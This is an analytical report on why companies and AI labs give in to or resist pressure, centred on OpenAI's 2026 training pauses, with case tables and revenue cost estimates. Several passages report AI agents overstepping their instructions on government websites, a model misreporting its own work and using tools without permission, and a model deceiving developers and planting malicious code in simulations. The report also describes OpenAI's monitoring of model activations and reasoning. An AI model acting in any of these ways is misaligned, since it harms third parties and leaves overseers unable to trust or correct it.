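OpenAI began slowing down soon after the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the tasks one by one and restarted those it considered safe. In early August a member of its technical staff, Michael Dalton, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

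A test result then gave it a second reason. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in December 2023, says that a model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without step-by-step human help:

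- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It disclosed on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

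OpenAI's pause was partial. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

The company also described a new monitoring system that would stay in place after the pause. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

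OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20 percent to the cost of running it. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but the monitoring cost will recur with every large run.

OpenAI was inconsistent about how much the break-in contributed to the slowdown. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Yet its post lists the incident first of two developments that made the work urgent, and some of the restrictions began immediately after it. The incident was clearly a cause of the wider slowdown. The halt to some work on Astra had a more specific cause, which was OpenAI's existing commitment in its framework to pause development at the Critical level while it worked on safeguards.

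Nobody in government is known to have ordered the pauses. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it planned to delay Astra. But officials were working on a process for evaluating models before release, and by August 10 lawmakers were pushing harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). After what had happened to Anthropic in June, OpenAI had good reason to delay the release before anyone forced it to.

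The staff petition's influence is harder to assess. Pachocki signed it in July and explained the pause to reporters in August, and OpenAI used the petition's word, "pacing", in the title of its announcement. The signatories may have persuaded OpenAI's leaders, but it seems more likely that the leaders already held the same view and expressed it in both the petition and the announcement. OpenAI was restricting its research before the petition became news, and Altman had said in a podcast interview the day before that the industry might have to pace development.

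OpenAI's action also differed from the petition's proposal to build tools for a coordinated slowdown. Altman said the company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

### Astra's release and the second pause

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it might be dangerous enough to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Altman acknowledged that "it took us a while to get it out", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI had never published a release date, so the length of the delay is uncertain, but it was probably weeks.

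The next day Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called for a halt at OpenAI alone. He argued in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) that neither Altman nor the company had shown enough judgement to be trusted with the technology. He also objected that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Marcus quoted the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the model could solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps.

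That objection is serious because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning in August, and within weeks it released Astra, which apparently needed to write down less of its reasoning. The company was willing to delay Astra while it improved security, but less willing to delay it because its reasoning would be harder to monitor.

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then accused the major labs of racing recklessly towards superintelligence, and several employees in the industry resigned. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs but admitted they might refuse, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This was close to what Trazzi had asked of DeepMind a year earlier, though Altman was only raising the possibility.

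On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again.

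The pause came within hours of the announcement, although the incidents had happened months earlier. Either the review had just found something worse, or OpenAI did not want to admit to the incidents without also announcing a response. Public pressure therefore probably mattered more here than it had in August. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing labs to slow down, and OpenAI was sending Brockman to a White House meeting on AI the following Tuesday. But no single campaign deserves much of the credit for the pause, and there is no sign that the government ordered it.

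OpenAI kept selling its existing models during the pause. It had released two more, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that week, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra: delayed or scrapped?

Three days after the second pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a flagship model planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently truthful with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

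Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The headline and first sentence of Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the release as delayed, while the Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

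"Scrapped" is accurate for GPT-6.1 Astra itself. OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-6 Astra was GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, with no version 6.1 in between. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor.

For customers, however, the effect was closer to a delay. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the problems that had stopped the release. Customers who might have had a new flagship in October got one on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks later. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

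The loss to OpenAI was therefore limited. If a new model added $10 billion a year in sales, as in the earlier invented example, a delay of two and a half to seven weeks would cost about $480 million to $1.35 billion, or less if customers were willing to wait. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. But some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and the cancellation left OpenAI with no new flagship to present at its annual developer conference the next day.

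Internal tests are the best explanation for this decision. Jain named the results that had disqualified the model. No campaign had singled it out, and no official is known to have asked OpenAI to hold it back. But the summer's incidents probably made OpenAI stricter. An agent overstepping its instructions had just embarrassed the company over the government websites, and another incident with a new model would have been much harder to excuse.

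OpenAI did not treat its existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the same way. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who works on these tests at the institute, still found the behaviour worrying because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

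OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale. The institute's tests differed from OpenAI's, so the results do not show that the released model was as bad as the cancelled one. But cancelling the successor only made paying customers wait, while withdrawing GPT-6 Astra would have taken a product away from them.

OpenAI also let outsiders test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access on October 26. It reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards customers would get had refused these requests throughout.

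SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. OpenAI made the correction within weeks and still released the model in November, so testing of this kind can lead a lab to change a flagship model with fairly little disruption.

### Is safety a convenient explanation?

Some people doubt that safety was the real reason for OpenAI's delays. A company with money or engineering problems would rather say that it was being careful, and outsiders can't inspect a model it never releases. Jackson points out that the public has to take OpenAI's word for much of this.

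Some evidence counts against the suspicion that OpenAI talks about danger to make its products sound powerful. The company does make bold claims for them, and it launched GPT-6 Astra with talk of artificial general intelligence. But it described GPT-6.1 Astra as less honest and less obedient than the model before it, which gives customers a reason not to trust it with their work. Jackson also notes signs that investors were reacting badly to the safety news, so OpenAI could not assume that more of it would raise the company's value.

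A better argument for the sceptics is that computing capacity was short. In the week after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to protect capacity for existing ones. Training and serving customers both need AI chips, so a lab that pauses training may free some of its chips for customers. Another popular flagship model in October could have made the shortage worse.

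A shortage fits the timing of the September decisions better than that of the August ones. OpenAI had restricted its research weeks before demand for GPT-6 Astra forced it to limit subscriptions. In September a shortage may well have made a pause less of a sacrifice. But a shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra completely, when the company could have raised the price or released the model to fewer people, much as it had just done with the Pro plan. No public figures show how much capacity, if any, the pauses freed.

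Others point to OpenAI's finances. In September Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. *Why OpenAI Paused Its IPO* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an online commentary, argues that rising costs, losses and unsettled markets were also to blame. That is plausible, but it concerns a share sale rather than a model release. A company worried about its income would normally want to release a better product sooner, so money trouble is a weak explanation for holding one back.

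Technical trouble is the alternative explanation for the cancellation that is hardest to separate from safety. An agent that falsely reports finishing a task, or uses a service nobody approved, is both dangerous and a bad product. Business customers might have complained about GPT-6.1 Astra even if they had never thought about AI risk. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, so this one might not have stayed on the market long. OpenAI therefore had less to lose by cancelling it, which makes the decision weaker evidence of what the company would do with a dangerous model that customers liked and that had no replacement on the way.

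The safety reasons may still have been real. OpenAI accepted a continuing monitoring cost and publicly admitted to behaviour that could expose it to lawsuits and new laws. It probably held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of the test results, at a time when it could afford the delay more easily than usual. Anthropic's June shutdown can't have been a commercial excuse, since the company publicly disputed the order that caused it.

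## What the cases share, where they differ and what else could explain them

Twenty disputes from 2017 to 2026 allow a rough test of the claim that companies give up small or embarrassing business and protect the rest. The second column shows the share of its revenue at the time that the company would have lost by conceding. The toxicity ratings are judgements. The last column shows which of Luders's four responses is closest to what the company did.

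| Case | Revenue at stake | Expected growth | Toxicity | Main pressure | Result and time taken | Reversal | Luders's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, ads beside extremist videos, 2017 | Very little | None | High | Advertisers | Conceded in weeks | None known | Accommodator |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | 0.007% | Up to 0.18%, plus cloud contracts | High | Staff | Conceded in 3 months | Yes, by 2025 | Accommodator |
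| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | None | 1.2–4% if it won 10–33% of the market | High | Staff, privacy reviewers, legislators | Stopped work in about 4 months | None known | Accommodator |
| IBM, face recognition, 2020 | Undisclosed, probably tiny | Unknown | High | Protests, legislators | Conceded in 2 weeks | In part, 2023 | Accommodator |
| Amazon, police face recognition, 2018–20 | Probably under 0.01% | Little sign of any | High | Civil rights groups, then protests | Refused for 2 years, then conceded | None, but narrowed | Conformer, then accommodator |
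| Microsoft, police face recognition, 2020 | None | Possible later sales | High | Protests, rivals' decisions | Conceded in under 3 weeks | None | Conformer |
| GitHub, ICE licence, 2019–20 | Under 0.0002% of Microsoft's | Little | High | Staff | Refused | – | Resister |
| Facebook, advertiser boycott, 2020 | 0.1–0.2% for each demand with an estimate | None | High | Advertisers, civil rights groups | Partly met 6 of 10 demands, over 2 years | In part, 2025 | Conformer |
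| Meta, face tagging, 2021 | None directly | None known | Medium | Courts | Ended it after 6 years of lawsuits | In part, from 2024 | Accommodator |
| Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, from 2021 | 0.02–0.07% | Up to 0.26% for Google | High | Staff | Refused | – | Resister |
| Unity, install fee, 2023 | None yet | Large | High | Customers | Narrowed in 10 days, cancelled in a year | None | Vacillator |
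| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Undisclosed, small | Unknown | High | Press, staff, activists | Cut off some services in 7 weeks | None | Vacillator |
| Anthropic and DeepMind, hunger strikes, 2025 | None yet | Most future sales | Medium | Activists | Refused | – | Resister |
| OpenAI, Sora 2, 2025 | Under 0.02% | Falling | Medium | Rights holders, Public Citizen | Added controls in weeks, refused to withdraw it | None | Accommodator |
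| Character.AI, minors' chat, 2025 | Up to 10% | Future adult users | High | Courts, regulators | Conceded in a year | None known | Accommodator |
| xAI, Grok image editing, 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown | High | Regulators | Restricted it in 3 weeks | None known | Accommodator |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, 2026 | Up to 1.5% | Unknown | High | Customers, staff | Changed terms in 3 days, kept the contract | None known | Vacillator |
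| Google, classified Pentagon work, 2026 | Undisclosed; an earlier award was up to 0.05% | High | Medium | Staff | Refused the same day | – | Resister |
| Anthropic, limits on military use, 2026 | None obvious | Unknown | Low | Pentagon | Refused in 2 days | – | Resister |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Undisclosed, core | High | Medium | US government | Complied the same day | Access later returned | Accommodator |

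The table omits OpenAI's delays in 2026, because no campaign had asked for them, and the November lawsuit against five AI companies, because no judge is known to have ruled on it.

Some placements in the last column are debatable. Facebook counts as a conformer because both of its costs were mostly low and it changed its hate speech rules when other platforms were changing theirs. Microsoft counts as a vacillator over Unit 8200 because it fired two protesters and then cut off some of the services they had objected to. Anthropic acted as a resister towards the Pentagon, although one would expect accommodation from its revenue figures.

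A company also shouldn't be called a resister just because it refused. Turner and De Fazio could avoid this mistake in Northern Ireland because cabinet minutes and letters showed what ministers feared before they decided. Only a few of the technology cases have similar evidence, such as Google's 2017 emails about Maven and its forecasts for Nimbus.

### Was a small business line necessary or sufficient?

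A concession does not have to be small relative to a company's income. Character.AI gave up something important to its income when it barred minors from open-ended chat. Unity did too, if expected income counts, because it cancelled a fee on its main product.

A business line's small size is not enough to make a company drop it when people campaign against it. GitHub kept its ICE licence, Google and Amazon kept Nimbus, and Google signed its classified deal in 2026. Staff objected strongly to all three, so being both small and toxic is not enough either.

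A looser version could still be true, if companies give up small lines more often than large ones. To count the cases, call a line small if giving it up would cost less than 2 percent of revenue. Three disputes have to be left out. Nobody outside xAI knows what Grok's image editing earned, the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic involved no business to drop, and Anthropic could not legally ignore the June order. The other 17 divide as follows:

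| | Conceded | Conceded in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, by revenue at the time | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Large, by revenue at the time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, by expected revenue | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Large, by expected revenue | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Leaving aside the partial concessions, eight cases fit the claim and five contradict it when concessions are measured by revenue at the time. Measuring by expected revenue gives the same totals, but two cases change category. Cancelling Unity's fee was a small concession by revenue at the time and a large one by expected revenue, so the case fits the claim only by the first measure. Stopping new AI models would also have been a small concession by the first measure and a large one by the second, but the labs refused the hunger strikers' demands, so that case fits the claim only by expected revenue.

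The count of eight cases for the claim and five against probably overstates the support for it. The decisions of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were linked and should probably count as one case. YouTube's changes count as small because they cost little, but they could count as large because they affected its main business. Dragonfly would also count as large if Google's managers confidently expected to win a third of the Chinese market. With all three adjustments, the count by expected revenue is four cases for the claim and seven against.

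Companies conceded fully in seven of the 14 disputes over business lines with small expected revenue, and in two of the three over lines with large expected revenue. These cases therefore don't suggest that campaigns win more easily over small lines, though three disputes are far too few to show that the opposite is true.

The cases are even less useful for judging the effect of toxicity, because businesses that nobody objects to rarely draw campaigns. The reasoning is also often circular, because the main evidence that a business is toxic is the size of the protest. Warnings made before a campaign are better evidence. Google's staff warned it about both Maven and Nimbus before any protest, and it dropped Maven but kept Nimbus.

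### Staff who are hard to replace

Perhaps Google gave up Maven because it needed to keep the people who objected. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is a qualitative survey of activism between 2013 and 2019 over autonomous weapons, AI ethics and safety, and employers' conduct. It attributes the early victories to AI researchers' shared culture and scarcity, but does not estimate a success rate. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

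In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers.

Researchers could also pressure institutions that did not employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected work on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. The protest helped end the company's rule that full-time staff had to settle disputes in private arbitration.

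If Google's workers were scarcer in 2018 than in 2026, and so had more leverage, that would explain why the company conceded in 2018 and refused in 2026. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) reports that large AI companies are doing more military work with less resistance from workers, though it describes its evidence as limited and informal.

GitHub's case is harder to explain this way, because the company refused to drop ICE as a customer in 2019, in the same tight labour market that Belfield describes. Its programmers may have been easier to replace than AI researchers, but Microsoft's government business probably mattered more.

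Belfield also suggests that employees had a kind of veto over military AI, because it needed their agreement as well as that of managers and the government. In 2018, managers and officials seemed to have overlooked the employees. By 2026, Google and the Pentagon could go ahead despite employees' objections, so employees no longer had a veto and may only ever have had a temporary advantage.

### Courts, regulators and customers

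Legal threats came before the concessions at Character.AI, Meta and xAI, but how much such threats matter depends on whether anyone can enforce them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compares two disputes with well-documented harm and organised opponents. Copyright holders who sued Anthropic in the United States won compensation and the destruction of pirated datasets. Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, has largely avoided paying fines in Europe because it has no office or assets there.

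No court or regulator was forcing Google to leave Maven or forcing Unity to drop its fee. Unity's developers, YouTube's advertisers and ChatGPT's subscribers could all take their money elsewhere. Belfield expected the type of customers a company has to matter, arguing that Google is more exposed to public opinion than Palantir, which relies on large clients.

But a large study of shoppers, described in the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, found that reactions to news about companies' environmental and social conduct often offset one another, because such issues divide customers. Unity's install fee did not divide its developers in the same way, since hardly any of them wanted to pay it.

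The outcomes match who applied the main pressure more closely than they match size. Customers, courts, regulators or other officials led in nine disputes, and companies gave at least some ground in all of them except Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Staff or activists led in seven, and companies gave ground in three. The other four involved a mixture. But patterns like this are easy to find after seeing the results, so this one needs testing on new cases as much as the original claim does.

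### Fear of precedent and promises that can be undone

GitHub worried about how other government customers would react if it cut off ICE, while Zuckerberg worried that giving in would encourage other campaigners. Neville (2022) found some support for Zuckerberg's worry in a laboratory experiment based on a real case, where an accommodating public response from a chief executive made the company seem a more attractive target for further activism. The experiment measured people's impressions, so it does not show how many campaigns would follow.

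Google's experience is consistent with that result. Its staff were organising against Dragonfly two months after they won on Maven, although the leak about Dragonfly would probably have provoked them even without that win. In an email quoted by Belfield, two of them called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Fear of precedent can explain why a company refuses a cheap demand, but not why it ever accepts one. A company may accept because it can reverse the decision later. Giving up $20 million a year permanently is equivalent to losing about $200 million today, using a 10 percent discount rate because later income is worth less. If the company expects to reverse the decision after two years, the loss is only about $35 million.

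Companies made nine of the concessions in the table before 2024 and have since at least partly reversed four of them. Pi and colleagues also found that successes were often partial or reversible. In one case, Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a formula that set budgets for people receiving care through Medicaid, a public health programme, but had still not finished by 2026. Even a court settlement may therefore need years of further pressure.

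However, the ease of reversing a concession doesn't explain why some companies conceded and others refused. GitHub could have declined to sell to ICE in 2019 and sold it another licence a year later. Any voluntary concession is easier to make if the company can reverse it, but the company still needs a reason to concede.

### The selection problem

Most of these disputes became famous because the company gave way or because many people protested. A complaint from a few engineers about a contract makes no news, whether the company quietly drops the contract or ignores them.

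Uneven press coverage can badly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose campaigners make 100 demands and companies accept 20. If the press covers 16 of the 20 concessions but only 8 of the 80 refusals, anyone relying on the news will see a success rate of 67 percent instead of 20 percent.

If the press treated small and large lines of business alike, this would make both look easier to win than they are. Campaigners' choices can create a false difference between them. Campaigners may target a company's core business only when they have unusual power over it, as Unity's developers did, which would make core demands look easier to win than they are. Or they may ask for much more when core business is involved. Google's staff wanted one contract to end, while one of the hunger strikers wanted Anthropic to stop developing frontier AI. A company that refuses such a sweeping demand might still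 accept a modest change to the same product. Facebook, for instance, tightened its advertising rules fairly readily in 2020.

To deal with this, researchers have to study which companies activists choose as well as what happens next. Lenox and Eesley did both in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets* (2009), where they built a model of an activist campaign and tested its predictions on campaigns against US companies from 1988 to 2003.

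Tactics also affect which disputes outsiders hear about. According to *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015), traditional activist groups rely on boycotts and protests, which are associated with more media attention, while religious groups and activist investors rely more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. A list of cases drawn from the news will therefore overrepresent boycotts and protests.

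Pi and colleagues acknowledge that their study has this problem too. They found 87 candidate disputes in academic work, news reports and a database of AI incidents, then narrowed them to 43. They kept adding cases until they learned nothing new from further ones. This is a sensible way to learn how disputes unfold, but it can't show how often campaigners win.

They also come close to the claim about core revenue when they argue that the campaign against Nimbus and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development both stalled partly because they challenged "core institutional interests". In the Nimbus case, they mean a binding contract that earned Google well under 1 percent of its revenue. This use of "core" is much broader and risks including anything a company refuses to give up.

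### What the statistical studies measure

The desegregation of Southern lunch counters offers a better test of whether protest works, because researchers could include places where nothing happened. Biggs and Andrews examined 334 Southern and border cities. Sit-ins took place in 66 of them between February and mid-April 1960, before any city in the study had desegregated its counters. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 cities had desegregated theirs. They used logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of an outcome, and controlled for local politics, income and civil rights organisations.

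A sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by about five, so a city with a 10 percent chance without a sit-in would have about a 36 percent chance with one, not 50 percent. An organised white opposition group cut the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five-sixths, which fits Luders's point that other people's reactions can make a concession expensive.

Biggs and Andrews caution that protest should have less effect when few people see it or when the target doesn't depend on the protesters' supporters. Both conditions fit a campaign against a classified military contract better than a boycott of a chatbot.

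King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, analysed US boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined. This is some of the best evidence for the part of the claim about toxicity, although it concerns the whole company's reputation rather than one product's.

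*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) examines how boycotts affect share prices and media coverage. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives the main figures, from 133 boycotts of 177 companies. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5 percent after the announcement and 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. The concession rate for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample excludes boycotts that newspapers didn't cover.

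It is hard to say how well these averages apply to today's technology companies. King found that large companies were more vulnerable to falling share prices and bad publicity, but that spare resources protected share prices. The largest technology companies are both large and rich. King later suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" now that boycotts are so common, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

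Activists' requests to a single company also differ. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action* (2006), Eesley and Lenox studied more than 600 actions over environmental issues in the United States between 1971 and 2003. They argue that a request's power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company, much as Luders argues that a target's costs depend on the particular demand. *What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (2014), a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, adds that companies have responded more to wealthier groups, to issues the public considers legitimate and to requests that several companies receive at once. The last point fits the police face recognition promises of June 2020.

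Companies may also answer a campaign with words alone. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that targeted companies made more public claims about their good works. GitHub did something similar when it promised $500,000 to nonprofits while keeping its contract with ICE.

By contrast, a much larger recent study found no evidence that companies spoke up more after nonprofit groups campaigned against them or their industry. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) used language models to find 9,917 public positions taken by 836 large US companies between 2008 and 2025. Companies did speak up more when an issue was prominent in the news. The two studies' results can both be right, because Conway and colleagues counted only positions on nine partisan issues, such as abortion and climate change, whereas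 a boycotted company can advertise its charity work without taking sides. Neither study measured whether companies changed what they sold.

Managers may have personal reasons to give in, apart from the company's interests. *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* (2025) finds that campaigns by nonprofits lead to bad personal outcomes for executives and leave shareholders dissatisfied. To test whether the campaigns cause these outcomes, it uses natural disasters and the gradual spread of state laws that protect critics from lawsuits meant to silence them, both of which changed how much campaigning companies faced. An executive who fears losing their job might accept a demand that hurts the company more than the campaign would.

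None of these studies measures the size of the business line that campaigners want a company to change. Biggs and Andrews have economic figures for whole cities, and King compares whole companies. Belfield and Pi et al. discuss bargaining power and business interests without measuring the revenue at stake. A proper test would need revenue figures for similar contracts and products at several companies, including those that nobody protested against. Companies rarely publish figures that detailed, and many of the numbers for Maven and Nimbus are public only because of leaks.

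## What the cases predict for demands on flagship releases

None of those studies had figures for the revenue that a demand would put at risk. Better figures for AI labs came out in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. They allow a rough estimate of what a lab would lose by holding back a flagship model.

### How the labs earn their money

Anthropic's only major product is its Claude family of models. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Customers who pay by usage supplied 80 percent of the 2026 revenue, and many of them have made no long-term commitment. More than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million each over the year to September, including about 250 that brought in at least $10 million.

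Anthropic's customers can take their money elsewhere, as Unity's developers could. But Unity's developers were the campaigners, whereas Anthropic's customers mostly want better models sooner. The threat of losing customers would therefore usually push a lab towards releasing a disputed model.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). Its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion over the same period. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and by late July its yearly run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, had passed $65 billion.

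OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI models, but Google and Meta do not. In 2025, Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion, mostly from advertising, and Meta took in about $200 billion, nearly all of it from ads. If companies protect their core revenue, Google and Meta should find it easier to hold a model back than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

The best-known delays of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic instead. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because those two labs also had the most alarming test results and incidents. Google's position is also less safe than its accounts suggest, because it uses Gemini in its search engine and sells it through its cloud business.

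### What a month's delay would cost

A lab that delays a new model goes on selling its older ones. It loses the revenue the new model would have added during the delay, and perhaps some customers who move to a rival and stay there. Over the first year, the cost is roughly

C = (g × R × m / 12) + (l × R)

where R is yearly revenue, g is the share that the new model would add, m is the length of the delay in months, and l is the share of revenue lost to rivals for the year.

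Take R as Anthropic's $65 billion run rate and assume that a new model adds 10 percent. A one-month delay then postpones about $0.54 billion of revenue. If the lab also loses 2 percent of its customers' spending, that costs another $1.3 billion a year, for a total of $1.84 billion. Both percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Revenue the new model adds | No customers lost | 2% lost for a year | 5% lost for a year |
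|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.27 billion | $1.57 billion | $3.52 billion |
| 10% | $0.54 billion | $1.84 billion | $3.79 billion |
| 25% | $1.35 billion | $2.65 billion | $4.60 billion |
| 50% | $2.71 billion | $4.01 billion | $5.96 billion |

The bottom row is probably too high for a single release. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew 47 percent over the whole quarter, to $17 billion. Some of that growth must have come from existing models.

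In most of the table, a lab loses more revenue from customers who leave than from postponed sales. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, a month's delay costs the lab 0.83 percent of a year's revenue. The lab loses more from departing customers if rivals take more than that share of its revenue for a year.

Some evidence suggests that customers respond to the quality of rival models. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links this to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. But OpenAI released Astra on September 3, so it could have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. Anthropic also said that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by almost half, so it is unlikely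 that many customers left altogether.

A lab can't save much by delaying a release. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, and some of its contracts require payment for capacity it doesn't use. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a month's delay would be expensive but would not threaten its survival.

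OpenAI's second-quarter figure works out to $26.8 billion a year, so a month's delay would cost it about $0.76 billion on the same assumptions. That is more than twice the $360 million it would have lost if everyone in QuitGPT's count had been a paying subscriber who left for a year. Even an unusually successful consumer boycott might therefore not make a month's delay worthwhile. The government's June order to Anthropic was much more powerful because it took away all the revenue from two models at once.

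### Demands from cheapest to most expensive

Campaigners can ask for much less than a delay, such as published test results or outside audits. Publishing results takes staff time and may embarrass a lab. Audits bring fees and a risk of leaks, and some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims, according to Franzen. Both measures should still cost far less than losing a month of sales.

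The other four demands can be priced with the same assumptions as before, a model that adds 10 percent and a 2 percent loss of customers if the lab acts alone:

- Staged access, in which a lab first gives a model to selected customers, would cost about $0.27 billion if it held back half the added revenue for a month and drove nobody away.
- A promise to pause under certain conditions would cost about $0.46 billion if there were a 10 percent chance of having to stop alone for six months.
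- A fixed delay of three months would cost about $2.9 billion.
- Cancellation would cost about $4.6 billion if the next model came six months later.

A longer delay would probably drive away more customers, so the last two estimates may be low. The order can also change. A year of staged access could cost more than a short delay, and a promise to pause only if every rival does the same costs almost nothing until the rivals agree.

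The earlier cases suggest that cost alone won't decide whether a company gives in. Staff and activists won about half as often as customers, courts and officials did, and companies refused some demands that would have cost them very little. The predictions below therefore also consider who would have to apply the pressure.

| Demand | Prediction | What would disprove it | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
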